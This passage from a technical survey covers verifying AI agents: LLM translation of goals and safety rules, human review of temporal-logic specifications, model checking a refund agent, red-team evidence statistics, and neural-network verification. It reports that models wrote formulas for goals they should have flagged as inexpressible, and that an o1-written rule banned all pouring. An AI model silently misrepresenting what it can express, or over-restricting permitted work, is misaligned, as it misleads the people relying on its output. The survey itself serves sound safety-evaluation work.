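Some goals cannot be expressed as a formula, and the correct response is then to report this. For example, a video-game tester might write a goal that refers to something missing from the planner's model of the game. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, collected 90 goals in informal English from employees of a planning company, most of whom had never used PDDL. Of these goals, 45 could not be expressed in the available vocabulary. Six models from 2025 handled between 92% and 96% of the 90 goals correctly, but each wrote a formula for two to four of the inexpressible ones. An earlier prompt had led to many more such formulas, until the researchers added a list of reasons why a goal might be inexpressible. These formulas are particularly misleading because the person who asked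 for one will assume that the system now covers the goal.

#### Rules for agents

Models can also write the rules that restrict an agent. In one test, OpenAI's o1 wrote rules in AgentSpec, a language for interrupting agents before they act. Given ten safety guidelines and 25 examples of dangerous tasks for a simulated household robot, it wrote ten rules. On tasks it had not seen, the rules had a reported precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. These figures are hard to interpret because the published description also gives 95.56% as the share of dangerous tasks stopped, which is the definition of recall. If the two terms have their usual meanings, 95.56% of the tasks the rules stopped were dangerous, and the rules missed 29% of the dangerous tasks.

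The individual errors are more informative. A guideline against pouring liquids "to prevent unsafe results" became a ban on all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a houseplant. A better translator would not fix this error, because the guideline itself was vague. The other two errors are ordinary translation failures. A rule about what may go on a stove missed a kettle full of wine, and the model turned a self-driving car's speed limit for fog and rain into a rule that applied only in the fast lane.

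### How well people read specifications

If models get meanings wrong, people have to notice the mistakes. Papers on formal methods often call specifications human-readable, but Siu, Leahy and Mann (*STL*, 2023) found 25 papers that made this claim, none of which had tested it on anyone but its own authors.

In one experiment, 62 people, some of whom knew formal methods, each saw 30 positions in a game of capture the flag on a grid, together with a specification in signal temporal logic that restricted the blue team's moves. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would keep blue's agents safe and win the game, whether some satisfying plan would lose, or whether no plan could satisfy the specification. Average accuracy was 45%, compared with 33% for random guessing.

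Participants usually judged valid specifications correctly, but they also usually approved those that allowed blue to lose. Wrongly approving a specification is the worse error when reviewing a safety rule. People who knew more about formal methods did somewhat better but also tended to be overconfident. Participants overall were almost equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

Participants had to imagine every plan that a formula allowed, which a model checker does far better than a person. The result shows that people cannot reliably foresee what a formula permits, though they may still understand what it means. A reviewer who approves a rule by eye faces roughly the same task.

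Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied more directly how well people understand linear temporal logic. The project began after two of them attended a talk on robot planning where the speaker made a mistake while introducing the logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. Over four rounds between 2020 and 2022, they surveyed three classes of students and 29 researchers who had already used the logic. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas. From the second round on, they also judged whether a given trace satisfied a formula.

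The students and researchers made errors in all three tasks, and the two groups' errors were similar. They had the most trouble writing formulas from English. Siu and colleagues summarise the common errors as misunderstanding "eventually" and "until", and overlooking or accidentally adding "always" and "eventually" operators. For example, somebody might write `request => F reply` and expect it to apply to every request. Without a `G` in front, the formula applies only to a request in the first step of the run.

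Greenman and colleagues distinguish such misconceptions from slips, and in the last round they asked students to think aloud so that the researchers could tell the two apart. The distinction matters for reviewing because a second look may catch a slip, but a reviewer who shares the author's misconception will approve the formula.

#### Training and presentation

There is little evidence that better presentation helps people understand specifications. Siu and colleagues presented specifications as formulas, indented English text or decision trees, and found no significant difference in accuracy. Newcomb and Ochoa recommend a tool called ltl2timeline, which draws a formula as a timeline, but their experiment evaluated the models' formulas, not how well people understood them.

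Training might work better. *Tempus fugit* (Bisping, Loch and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser game in which the player is a wizard whose spells work only when a temporal formula is true. The player sets four atoms turn by turn, and the growing trace stays visible at the top of the screen. The game deliberately leaves the formulas on its cards unexplained so that players have to learn to read them. The paper does not measure what players learn, and its authors expect that firm knowledge will require teaching beyond the game.

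### Why the user has to decide

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, argues that only the user can say whether a specification is right. A program can test code against a specification, but to test the specification itself, it would need an independent record of what the user meant, and that exists only in the user's head. The article is about AI-written code, though the argument applies equally to rules for agents.

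Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or may want to drop every number that occurs twice, which gives 1, 3, 4. Both readings are reasonable. A better language model might pick the more common one, but the request alone doesn't show which one this user meant.

Tools should therefore prompt the user with a few easy questions. TiCoder, which Lahiri describes, generates several candidate programs from one request, finds inputs for which their outputs differ, and prompts the user to pick the right output. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written programs they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but it suggests that people are much better at judging a concrete case than a general description.

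The argument assumes that the user already has a definite intention, but people often form one only when they see an awkward case. The user is also not always the person with the most at stake. For example, the engineers who write the specification for a dressing robot are not the people it will dress.

### Faults that a program can find alone

A program can detect some faults in a specification without anyone explaining what it was meant to say. The simplest is that no trace can satisfy it. The opposite fault is that every trace satisfies it. For example, `G ( pay => O pay )` forbids nothing because `O` includes the present step. The program can check for both faults by searching for one trace that satisfies the formula and another that violates it.

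A subtler fault appears when rules can hold together only in runs where nothing relevant happens. Suppose three people at the retailer each contribute a sensible rule:

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Pay in the step after a request | `G ( request => X pay )` |
| Log each request in the step after it | `G ( request => X log )` |
| Make only one tool call per step | `G !( pay & log )` |

A search finds a trace that satisfies all three rules, but only because no customer in it ever requests anything. Once a customer makes a request, the next step must contain both a payment and a log entry, which the third rule forbids. Adding `F request` to the search exposes the conflict, because no trace satisfies all four formulas. FRET's realisability check would also find it, since customers, not the agent, decide when to make a request.

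An "if … then" rule holds vacuously when its "if" part never occurs. A model checker may therefore report that the agent always pays after a request simply because the environment model contains no requests, perhaps through a misspelt event name. One test is to replace *pay* in the first rule with *false* and run the checker again. The altered rule forbids requests altogether, so if it still holds, the model contains no requests and the original result is not evidence that the agent pays after one.

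These tests can be run without knowing what the user wanted, but this also limits them. The override formula passes them all because it is satisfiable, some traces violate it, and its condition occurs in ordinary operation. It lacks a prohibition, but no program can infer from the formula that the user wanted one.

### One trace that separates two readings

To find out what somebody wants, it helps to show them a run on which two candidate formulas disagree. Suppose the agent can change the amount of a refund, and let *change* be the atom for this. "Confirm before paying" then has at least two readings. On the looser one, any earlier confirmation is enough:

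`G ( pay => Y O confirm )`

On the stricter one, the customer must have confirmed since the last change:

`G ( pay => Y ( !change S confirm ) )`

| Events, in order | Looser formula | Stricter formula |
|---|---|---|
| confirm, pay | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| pay, confirm | Violated | Violated |
| change, confirm, pay | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| confirm, change, pay | Satisfied | Violated |

The retailer can find out which formula it has from the fourth run, but not from the first three, although those are natural test cases. In the fourth run, a customer confirms a refund of £40, then the agent lowers it to £25 and pays £25. The retailer only has to say whether that is acceptable, and does not need to read either formula.

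A program can find this run by searching for a trace that satisfies the looser formula but violates the stricter one. It can, for instance, run the two formulas' automata side by side until one accepts and the other does not. The shortest such trace has three steps. The search in the other direction finds nothing, because every trace that satisfies the stricter formula also satisfies the looser one. If both searches had found nothing, the formulas would be equivalent and no clarifying question would be needed.

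The stricter formula still allows a payment that the customer never confirmed if one tool call can change the amount and pay it in the same step. Comparing it with a third formula that forbids such a payment would produce another short run for the retailer to judge.

People cannot discover that they disagree about what an atom means by reading traces written in atoms. One engineer may take *confirm* to mean that the agent has asked "Shall I refund £25?", while another takes it to mean that the customer has answered yes. Both will approve the same formula and the same rows of the table. Showing people the actual messages and tool calls is therefore safer, for example those from a run in which the agent asks, receives no answer and pays two seconds later.

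#### Asking many such questions

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) applies this idea to millions of candidate formulas. The program starts with a few finite traces that the user has labelled acceptable or unacceptable, and lists every formula up to a chosen size that fits the labels. It takes the smallest as its hypothesis and compares it with another candidate. If some trace satisfies only one of the two, the user labels that trace, and the program discards every formula that doesn't fit the new label. If no such trace exists, the two formulas are equivalent, and the program drops the other candidate without asking the user. When no other candidates remain, the program returns the hypothesis.

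In the main example, a robot picks up objects and delivers them. The user wants every pickup to be followed later by a delivery, with no other pickup in between. At one point the program's hypothesis requires only a later delivery, and the program presents a run in which the robot picks up, picks up again and then delivers. The user rejects this run, which eliminates the hypothesis. The program may also present a question in plain English about whether something required is missing. With one such hint, the program found the rule after 16 labelled runs, compared with 20 without the hint.

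The researchers tested the method on 36 rules and up to 5.1 million candidates. When the program compared its hypothesis with every alternative, it always found the right rule. It started from ten labelled runs and needed on average 6.2 more, or 2.5 more when its queries covered only runs that were possible in a given environment. The researchers also proved that the method finds the intended rule whenever that rule is among the candidates.

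The "user" in these experiments was a program that already knew the rule. A real person will sometimes mislabel a run, and a single wrong label can eliminate the intended rule, because each answer permanently removes every formula inconsistent with it. A practical version would need to repeat some questions or let people take answers back. The method also cannot find a rule that uses an atom missing from its list. If the retailer's list lacks *change*, no sequence of questions will lead to the stricter formula.

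### Deliberate mistakes

Another way to test a specification is to check whether it rejects behaviour known to be bad. Lahiri describes two measures of quality based on examples. A specification is sound if it accepts all the correct examples, and complete to the extent that it rejects examples that someone has deliberately made incorrect. (For a verifier, "sound" and "complete" describe its verdicts instead.) Both measures can be used before anyone has built the system.

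For the refund rule, a program could start from the correct run "confirm, pay" and create four incorrect runs by deleting the confirmation, swapping the two events, inserting a change between them, or adding a second payment. The looser formula rejects the first two, so its completeness on this small set is 50%. The stricter one also rejects the third and scores 75%. Neither rejects the double payment, so the retailer needs another rule.

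A higher score is better only if the spoiled runs are actually wrong. If the retailer is happy for the agent to raise a refund after the customer has confirmed it, rejecting such a run is a fault, and someone has to point that out. Lahiri adds that the alterations should resemble mistakes that people and AI systems actually make. A specification that rejects many absurd runs may still accept a faulty run that occurs in practice.

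The measures have caught errors that experts missed. Expert reviewers had labelled an AI-written specification for finding the elements common to two lists as "strong". It required only that every element of the result occur in both lists and that no element occur twice. An empty result always satisfies both requirements, just as an agent that never pays satisfies the refund rule. The automated check found the gap, and the repaired specification requires that an element be in the result if and only if it is in both lists. Across the evaluation, the check exposed three wrongly labelled specifications and two inconsistent ones.

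An engineer can also introduce errors into the formula instead of the runs. The misconceptions that Greenman and colleagues catalogued would be a good source of changes because they are mistakes people actually make. For example, replacing the weak "until" in `!pay W confirm` with the ordinary one gives `!pay U confirm`. A run in which the customer never confirms and the agent never pays satisfies the first formula but violates the second, which requires a confirmation to happen eventually. If the retailer considers that run acceptable, the draft is correct on a point that many human authors would get wrong.

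### Translating back into English

An easier check is to translate the formula back into English and compare the result with the original requirement. A faithful translation of `G ( confirm => F pay )` is "whenever the customer confirms, the agent eventually pays". The retailer can see immediately that this is not what it asked for.

The translator should see only the formula and the definitions of its atoms. A model that has also seen the requirement may paraphrase the requirement instead of translating the formula. In Newcomb and Ochoa's study, each model explained its own formula in the same answer. Newcomb and Ochoa found these explanations helpful for difficult formulas, but they could already read temporal logic. With FRET, the restricted English sentence already serves as a translation of the formula.

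Even a perfect translation has to be read carefully. Participants in Siu and colleagues' study did no better with English text than with formulas, although the English was close to a symbol-by-symbol rendering and smoother prose might have helped. Omissions are especially hard to notice. For example, the faulty override formula becomes "whenever the automatic mode is on and no special condition applies, manual override is allowed at the next step". This looks right next to the original requirement, which allowed the override except under special conditions. The missing prohibition is much easier to see in a run where an operator uses the override during a special condition and the formula still holds.

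## Checking a modelled system against the requirement

Once the retailer has an environment model and a formula it trusts, a model checker can work out whether the model satisfies the formula. If it doesn't, an ordinary model checker can usually produce a run that breaks the rule. A probabilistic model checker also computes how likely a violation is. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual workflow. The tool expands a short description of the model into a full list of states and transitions, solves a set of equations for the probability, and on request extracts more information, such as the policy that achieves it.

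### Turning the formula into states to reach

The formula `F paid_wrongly` only concerns reaching a state, so a checker can apply it to the refund chain directly. Other formulas depend on what happened earlier. Suppose the retailer wants to know how often the agent pays wrongly after the warehouse has already passed the item once:

`F ( verified & F paid_wrongly )`

If a run is now in *request*, its chance of satisfying this formula depends on whether it has ever been in *verified*, which the state *request* does not record. To track this, the checker translates the formula into an automaton with three states: *q0* (no pass yet), *q1* (a pass has occurred) and *q2* (a wrongful payment has followed a pass). The automaton takes one step whenever the chain does, and the checker pairs their states. Only six of the 12 possible pairs can occur. Three are final, and the other three behave as follows.

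| Current pair | Possible next pairs |
|---|---|
| *request*, *q0* | *verified*, *q1* (0.95); *paid wrongly*, *q0* (0.01); *request*, *q0* (0.04) |
| *verified*, *q1* | *paid correctly*, *q1* (0.98); *request*, *q1* (0.02) |
| *request*, *q1* | *verified*, *q1* (0.95); *paid wrongly*, *q2* (0.01); *request*, *q1* (0.04) |

The formula is true exactly when the run reaches the pair *paid wrongly*, *q2*, so its probability is again that of reaching a state, here about 0.021%. The chance of any wrongful payment is about 1.06%, so only about one wrongful payment in fifty follows a pass, and the retailer should look for the cause in payments made before any pass.

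### Solving the refund chain

The requirement was `P<=0.01 [ F paid_wrongly ]`. Let *x* be the probability of ever reaching *paid wrongly* from *request*, and *y* the same probability from *verified*. From *paid wrongly* itself it is 1, and from *paid correctly* it is 0. The probability in each state is the average of the probabilities in the next states, weighted by how likely each next state is:

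```
x = 0.04x + 0.95y + 0.01
y = 0.02x
```

Substituting the second equation into the first gives 0.941*x* = 0.01, so *x* is about 0.01063, or 1.06%. The modelled system narrowly fails the requirement because 5.9% of cases return to *request* and face the 1% risk again. At a million refunds a year, the model predicts about 600 more wrongful payments than the requirement allows.

Real models can have millions of such equations, and most tools solve them by value iteration. The tool starts with a guess for the value of every state, puts the guesses into the right-hand sides, and repeats with the results. The table shows *x* when the guesses for *request* and *verified* both start at 0 and when both start at 1.

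| Round | *x*, starting from 0 | *x*, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000% | 100% |
| 2 | 1.040% | 6.900% |
| 3 | 1.061% | 3.176% |
| 4 | 1.062% | 1.258% |
| 6 | 1.063% | 1.068% |
| 8 | 1.063% | 1.063% |

The middle column is also the probability of a wrongful payment within that many steps. This probability can only rise with more rounds, so the checker could reject the requirement after round 2. The checker could never prove a requirement from this column alone, because the true value might still be higher. Many tools used to stop once the numbers barely changed between rounds. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) states that this rule can give arbitrarily wrong results. Calculating from both below and above, as in the table, shows how large the remaining error can be.

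### When the probabilities are intervals

As before, the checker finds the worst distribution that the intervals allow by giving as much probability as possible to the worst outcomes. It ranks *paid wrongly* as worst, with a value of 1, followed by *request* with *x* and *verified* with 0.02*x*. Reversing the order gives the best case.

| Case | To *verified* | To *paid wrongly* | Back to *request* | Ever pays wrongly |
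|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.97 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.52% |
| Single numbers | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.06% |
| Worst | 0.93 | 0.015 | 0.055 | 1.62% |

The 1% limit lies between the best and worst cases, so the model neither proves nor refutes the requirement. A tool that checks only the worst case will report that the requirement fails. That result means that some chain within the intervals violates the requirement, but it is not evidence that the real agent makes wrong payments too often.

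More data could settle the question only if it narrowed the estimate of how often the agent pays wrongly per round, because nearly all the doubt comes from that rate. If the retailer knew that the rate was exactly 1% and kept the other intervals, the result would range from 1.04% to 1.09%, and the requirement would certainly fail. With the other probabilities at their single values, the requirement holds if the rate is below about 0.94%.

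The logs described earlier contained 4,000 steps from *request*, 40 of them wrongful payments. To distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 0.94% with the same 99% confidence intervals, the retailer would need about 200,000 steps, assuming the frequencies stayed the same. With Hoeffding's inequality, which *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) applies to counts of this kind, it would need more than seven million. But if only 20 of the original 4,000 steps had been wrongful payments, those steps would have been enough to show that the requirement holds. The amount of data needed depends mostly on how close the true rate is to the limit. When an agent is this close, improving it may take less work than measuring it.

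### When the agent can choose

Suppose the agent can either wait for the warehouse, as in the chain, or accept a photograph and pay at once. In this invented example, 1.25% of payments based on photographs are wrongful. The model is now a Markov decision process. The query `Pmax=? [ F paid_wrongly ]` returns the highest probability of a wrongful payment under any policy. That probability is 1.25%, from always accepting photographs, and it is the relevant figure if nobody knows how the agent will choose. If the retailer can dictate the policy, the relevant figure is the lowest probability, which `Pmin=? [ F paid_wrongly ]` returns as 1.06%, from always waiting.

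Value iteration barely changes. For `Pmin`, the tool computes the right-hand side for each action in each round and keeps the smaller result:

`x = min( 0.04x + 0.95y + 0.01, 0.0125 )`

The action that gives the minimum in each state is the best policy, so the tool produces a plan as well as a number.

Robust value iteration adds a step in which nature chooses the worst allowed distribution for each action. The tool finds this distribution by ranking the next states, and then compares the actions. The ranking can change as the values change, so the tool repeats it in every state and every round. Suilen and colleagues point out that the method is efficient only if the worst distribution is easy to find, which it is for intervals because the tool only has to sort the next states. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a proof that checking PCTL on interval decision processes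 takes polynomial time.

The robust answer can reverse which action is chosen. Suppose the retailer has far more records on photographs, so it knows that between 1.2% and 1.3% of those payments are wrongful. Waiting is better when each probability is a single number, but its worst case is 1.62%, so the robust policy is to accept photographs. The retailer may not want that policy, because the interval doesn't account for fraudsters who adapt to the policy.

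Small intervals around a model's probabilities can affect the result more than the agent's decisions do. Volk and colleagues model a children's board game in which players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. With a fair die, the best strategy wins 63% of the time. If the chance of each face may lie anywhere between 5/36 and 7/36, the best achievable chance of winning ranges from 43% to 80%, a much larger difference than the players' strategy makes.

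### Tools, and why models get too big

The main general-purpose tools are PRISM, Storm and the Modest Toolset. *UMB* (Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026) presents a common file format that lets one tool build a model and another solve it. In one example, Storm took under 3 seconds to generate an 11,475-state model of an attack on Bitcoin and reduce it to 7,551 states. A program from the Modest Toolset then solved it in 13 seconds, while the researchers stopped Storm's own method after two minutes without a result. The current versions of PRISM and Storm accept interval models. *IntervalMDP.jl* (Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2024) describes a package that solves such models on graphics processors, using less time and memory than earlier tools on the paper's examples.

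People also use these tools outside the laboratory. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) survey 25 years of applications in *Probabilistic Model Checking*. These include mobile robots in offices and care homes, whose control software runs a model checker repeatedly to plan tasks as their maps change. In a sea trial, underwater vehicles collecting data from sensors did better with policies from a model checker than with hand-designed ones.

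The main obstacle is the number of states. One refund case has four. If the agent handles 20 cases at once and each can be in any of its four states, the whole system has 4<sup>20</sup> states, or about 1.1 trillion. Storing them at roughly 50 bytes each would take 55 terabytes. Every extra case multiplies the total by four, so a computer with four times the memory can handle only one more case.

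The modeller can often avoid listing every state. If the 20 cases do not affect each other, checking one is enough. If they do interact, perhaps because they share an inspector, but are otherwise interchangeable, the checker only needs to track how many cases are in each state, and there are 1,771 ways to divide 20 cases among four states. Storm can make some of these reductions automatically by merging states that behave identically, which removed 95% of the roughly 22,500 states in the full board game. Tools can also use a decision diagram, which stores regular patterns once. For the same game, a diagram with 946 nodes replaced nearly 45,000 transitions.

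The size of model that a tool can handle therefore depends heavily on how regular the model is. In 2006, researchers checked models of the Bluetooth protocol with more than 10 billion states, but an irregular model with far fewer states may not fit in memory. Another remedy is to prove properties of each component and combine the results. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this for AI systems but note that some components, such as those that recognise objects, have no formal specification to verify them against.

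A model-checking result also applies only to the system sizes checked. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a 2005 conjecture about which starting positions make a certain network algorithm slowest to recover from errors. Model checking supported the conjecture, but researchers took more than ten years to prove it in general.

No tool could list the states of the language model inside the refund agent. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that such models process), there are 10<sup>5,000</sup> possible conversations of 1,000 tokens. The refund chain replaces all of them with a few probabilities estimated from logs. Dantas and colleagues list inaccurate formal models among the weak points in the verification of agents, and a checker cannot detect this fault because it analyses only the formal model.

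### Checking by simulation

Statistical model checking generates many random runs of the system, counts how many violate the requirement, and computes a confidence interval for the probability of a violation. It does not list the system's states, and the number of runs it needs does not depend on how many there are. It also works on a system whose inner workings are unknown, so the retailer can run the real agent, including its language model, against simulated customers.

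Budde and colleagues give the most common formula for the number of runs, which comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

`runs >= ln(2/d) / (2 * e^2)`

Here *e* is the largest acceptable error and *d* is the acceptable chance of a larger one. To estimate a probability to within 0.002 with 95% confidence, the retailer sets *e* to 0.002 and *d* to 0.05, and needs about 461,000 runs. The formula assumes that the runs are independent, each has the same chance of a violation, and each ends with a clear verdict. As with the transition probabilities, the Clopper–Pearson method needs less data. It takes about 240,000 runs in the worst case, when the probability is one half, and only about 11,000 when it is near 1%.

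Because the retailer cannot assume that the probability is near 1%, it can use a small batch of runs to find a rough range and then calculate how many more it needs. It must also allow for the chance that the first range is wrong. Budde and colleagues warn against adding runs until the interval looks narrow enough, because the interval then misses the true value more often than the stated confidence level allows.

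An error of 0.002 is too large to settle the refund question, since an estimate of 1.06% would allow a true probability anywhere from 0.86% to 1.26%. Distinguishing 1.06% from 1% takes about 4.7 million runs by Hoeffding's inequality, or about 100,000 by Clopper–Pearson. When the model is small enough, solving the equations takes much less computation.

The software also needs checking. Of the ten tools in Budde and colleagues' survey that let users set the precision in advance when estimating a probability, only two used a provably sound method by default, and both used a Hoeffding-type formula, which requires more runs than necessary. Many of the others relied on the bell curve, which is a poor approximation for very rare events. In one example, the average cost comes entirely from an expensive event that occurs about once in 1,000 runs. With 500 runs, the textbook 95% interval contained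 the true average only about 39% of the time, roughly the chance that the event occurred at least once in those runs.

Simulation also has difficulty with free choices, because a program cannot simulate "the customer may do anything" without picking something for the customer to do. It can try many strategies and keep the most harmful, but that strategy will have ranked first partly by luck. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (2025) compares this to tossing fair coins in a million separate experiments and keeping only the experiment with the most heads. Those tosses alone would probably make the coin look biased. The retailer therefore needs fresh runs to measure the chosen strategy, and a more harmful one may still exist.

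### Failures too rare to count

Even estimating the probability of very rare failures becomes impractical. *Probability Estimation with Truncated Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2019) calculates that estimating a probability to within one in a million, with 99.9% confidence, requires about 3.8 trillion runs by the Hoeffding-type formula.

Showing that the failure rate is below a limit takes far fewer runs, if none of them fails. If each run fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Once this falls below 5%, the retailer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*. This takes about 3/*p* runs, which is why 3,000 failure-free test conversations supported a limit of one in a thousand. *R-BED* (2026) gives 29 and 299 runs for limits of 10% and 1%. A limit of one in a million requires about 3 million runs without a failure, and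 a single failure raises that to about 4.7 million.

These figures hold only if the runs are independent and come from the same distribution as real use, the system does not change, and every failure is noticed. Each of these conditions is doubtful for a language-model agent. Three million conversations generated from 500 templates are not three million independent tests. If the program that grades them misses half the failures, finding none supports only an upper limit of two in a million on the failure rate. And if the developer fixes the agent after a failure, the earlier runs tested a different agent, so the count of runs has to start again.

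Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a test with no harmful outputs provides. Suppose a model produces harmful output either once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. A clean run of 520 prompts, the size of one well-known test set, is 77% as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so it is only weak evidence for the lower rate. The same test set is quite informative about harms that occur about once in 100 prompts. Kaur concludes that current test sets are adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

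A better test can replace many prompts. Kaur imagines a skilled attack that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed attack would be nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one, so it would provide as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts in the earlier comparison. These percentages are invented, and in practice someone would have to establish them. An attack that succeeded against 90% of both safe and unsafe models would provide no evidence about whether a model is safe.

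### From testing to proof

The full scale of verifiers from Dalrymple and colleagues has 11 levels. The examples are illustrations.

| Level | What the verifier does | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee | The developer says the agent is careful |
| 1 | Tests the system ad hoc | Staff try some awkward conversations |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests | Every candidate agent faces the same 2,000 conversations |
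| 3 | Fills test templates at random | Scripts with random items, prices and complaints |
| 4 | Chooses new tests in response to the system's outputs | A program keeps rewording messages that nearly obtained a wrongful refund |
| 5 | Also uses the system's internal states | The same search, guided by activity inside the language model |
| 6 | Would cover every input if it ran for ever | Sampling from all possible conversations |
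| 7 | Combines level 6 with a search guided by internal states | The same sampling, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | Also bounds how much remains uncovered after a finite time | A week of searching, with a known limit on what it has missed |
| 9 | Gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, or proves that it is zero | The worst case of 1.62%, computed by a model checker |
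| 10 | Does the same with a proof that people can read | The two equations behind that worst case |

Below level 8, a search that finds nothing gives no measure of how much it missed. The refund result reaches level 10 because the chain is small enough that anyone can solve its equations by hand. Level 9 is more realistic for a large model. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that level 9 is enough for a formal proof, since people only need to understand the proof checker, which can be a few hundred lines long.

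Statistical model checking does not fit neatly into the scale. It produces a definite number after a finite time, as level 8 requires, but the number measures how often the system fails rather than how much of its behaviour the test has covered. It is also not sound in the sense of level 9, because a 95% confidence bound can be wrong. *Bounding the Black Box*, which proposes certifying AI systems by statistical bounds, says that regulators and the law would have to explicitly accept this remaining chance of error. It also warns that conservative formulas such as Hoeffding's could lead developers to retrain or abandon systems that are safe enough.

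The level 10 result for the refund agent still fails to establish the 1% requirement, so a high level does not mean that the system is safe. The scale also ranks the verifier separately from the world model. The 1.62% bound is proved for a model with four states and a few intervals, while the 3,000 test conversations at level 3 run the language model itself. The tests may therefore reveal any new trick that customers have found since the retailer collected its logs, which the proof will not do.

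## Proving properties of systems that contain neural networks

The model checker's results for the refund chain prove nothing about the neural network inside the agent. To prove a property of a neural network, researchers treat it as a function that turns one list of numbers into another. They state what must be true of the output for every input in some set.

### Writing the property down

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft made of 45 small networks. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and scores five possible advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. One property requires that "clear of conflict" never have the lowest score while another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The formal specification expresses "straight ahead" and "approaching" as ranges of input values,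 and the requirement on "clear of conflict" as a comparison between output scores.

Most verification tools read such properties in the VNN-LIB format. Its first version had no exact grammar, and tools accepted incompatible variants of it. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives the second version a formal syntax and semantics.

Take a very small network that computes *y* = ReLU(2*x* − 1) − ReLU(*x*). ReLU, a common building block of networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. To check that *y* is at most 0.5 whenever *x* is between 0 and 1, an engineer writes (after a line with the version number):

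```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 0.5))
```

The last line negates the property because a VNN-LIB query describes a counterexample. If a solver finds an input that satisfies all three assertions, the property is false. If the solver shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property.

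Computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, while many solvers reason about exact real numbers. An engineer who writes `real` instead of `float32` therefore accepts that the proof might not hold for the network as it actually runs. Version 2.0 also lets a query refer to several networks, or to two copies of the same one. With two copies, an engineer can compare two runs and require that the output never falls when a certain input rises.

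VNN-LIB describes the numbers that enter and leave the network, and these rarely have natural units. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, present a higher-level language for writing the property in metres or other meaningful quantities. In their example, a network steers a car along a straight road in a crosswind. The edges of the road are 3 metres from the centre line. At each step the wind speed can change by at most 1, and the position sensor can be wrong by at most 0.25 metres. The network receives the current and previous sensor readings and outputs a change in sideways velocity. Whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre, the output must satisfy:

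`-1.25 < change + 2*current - previous < 1.25`

If the middle expression were exactly zero, the sensor perfect and the wind steady, the car would be back on the centre line at the next step. The network's output may move it off the line by up to 1.25 metres. The error in the current reading counts twice and contributes up to 0.5 metres, the error in the previous reading up to 0.25, and the wind up to 1. The total stays below 3 metres, so the car stays on the road.

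Daggitt and colleagues proved this part in Agda, a proof assistant, for every controller that satisfies the inequality. Vehicle translates the inequality into two queries for the solver Marabou, which checks the actual network. The translation has to account for rescaling, since the network receives 3.25 metres as 0.90625. Vehicle can also turn the property into a training penalty, which makes the property more likely to hold but doesn't guarantee it, so the solver still has to check the trained network.

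### Why "recognises a pedestrian" has no such statement

To write "the network recognises every pedestrian" in VNN-LIB, someone would have to define the set of images that show a pedestrian as a condition on pixel values. Nobody knows how to do this, which is why developers train networks on labelled photographs. If they had an exact condition, an ordinary program could evaluate it and they wouldn't need the network. For this reason, Daggitt and colleagues say their method is hard to apply to vision and language.

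Researchers usually prove local robustness. They take a photograph that a person has labelled and require the network to give the same label to every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most a small amount. This requirement is exact, but it covers only images very close to the chosen photographs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for indoor robots that moves the camera by about a hundredth of a millimetre. A photograph of a pedestrian in an unusual coat would be far outside the range covered. Local robustness also doesn't guarantee that the labels are correct, since a network that labels every image "pedestrian" is perfectly robust.

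Another benchmark uses a second network to generate the images. The generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws a vehicle at that distance. The property requires the first network's estimate of the distance to be close to the distance given to the generator. This defines "judges distance correctly" exactly over five inputs, but the proof covers only images that the generator can draw. The generator is an opaque trained simulator, a kind of world model that Dalrymple and colleagues place near the bottom of their scale.

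### A small proof by bounds

For the small network above, the simplest method computes the range of each part and combines the ranges.

| Range of *x* | ReLU(2*x* − 1) | ReLU(*x*) | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | −1 to 0.5 |

The first row does not prove that *y* is at most 0.5. Its upper bound of 1 combines the highest value of the first part, which occurs at *x* = 1, with the lowest value of the second, which occurs at *x* = 0, although no single input produces both. Splitting the range at 0.5 reduces this overestimate enough to show that *y* is at most 0.5 in both halves, so the property holds for every *x* from 0 to 1.

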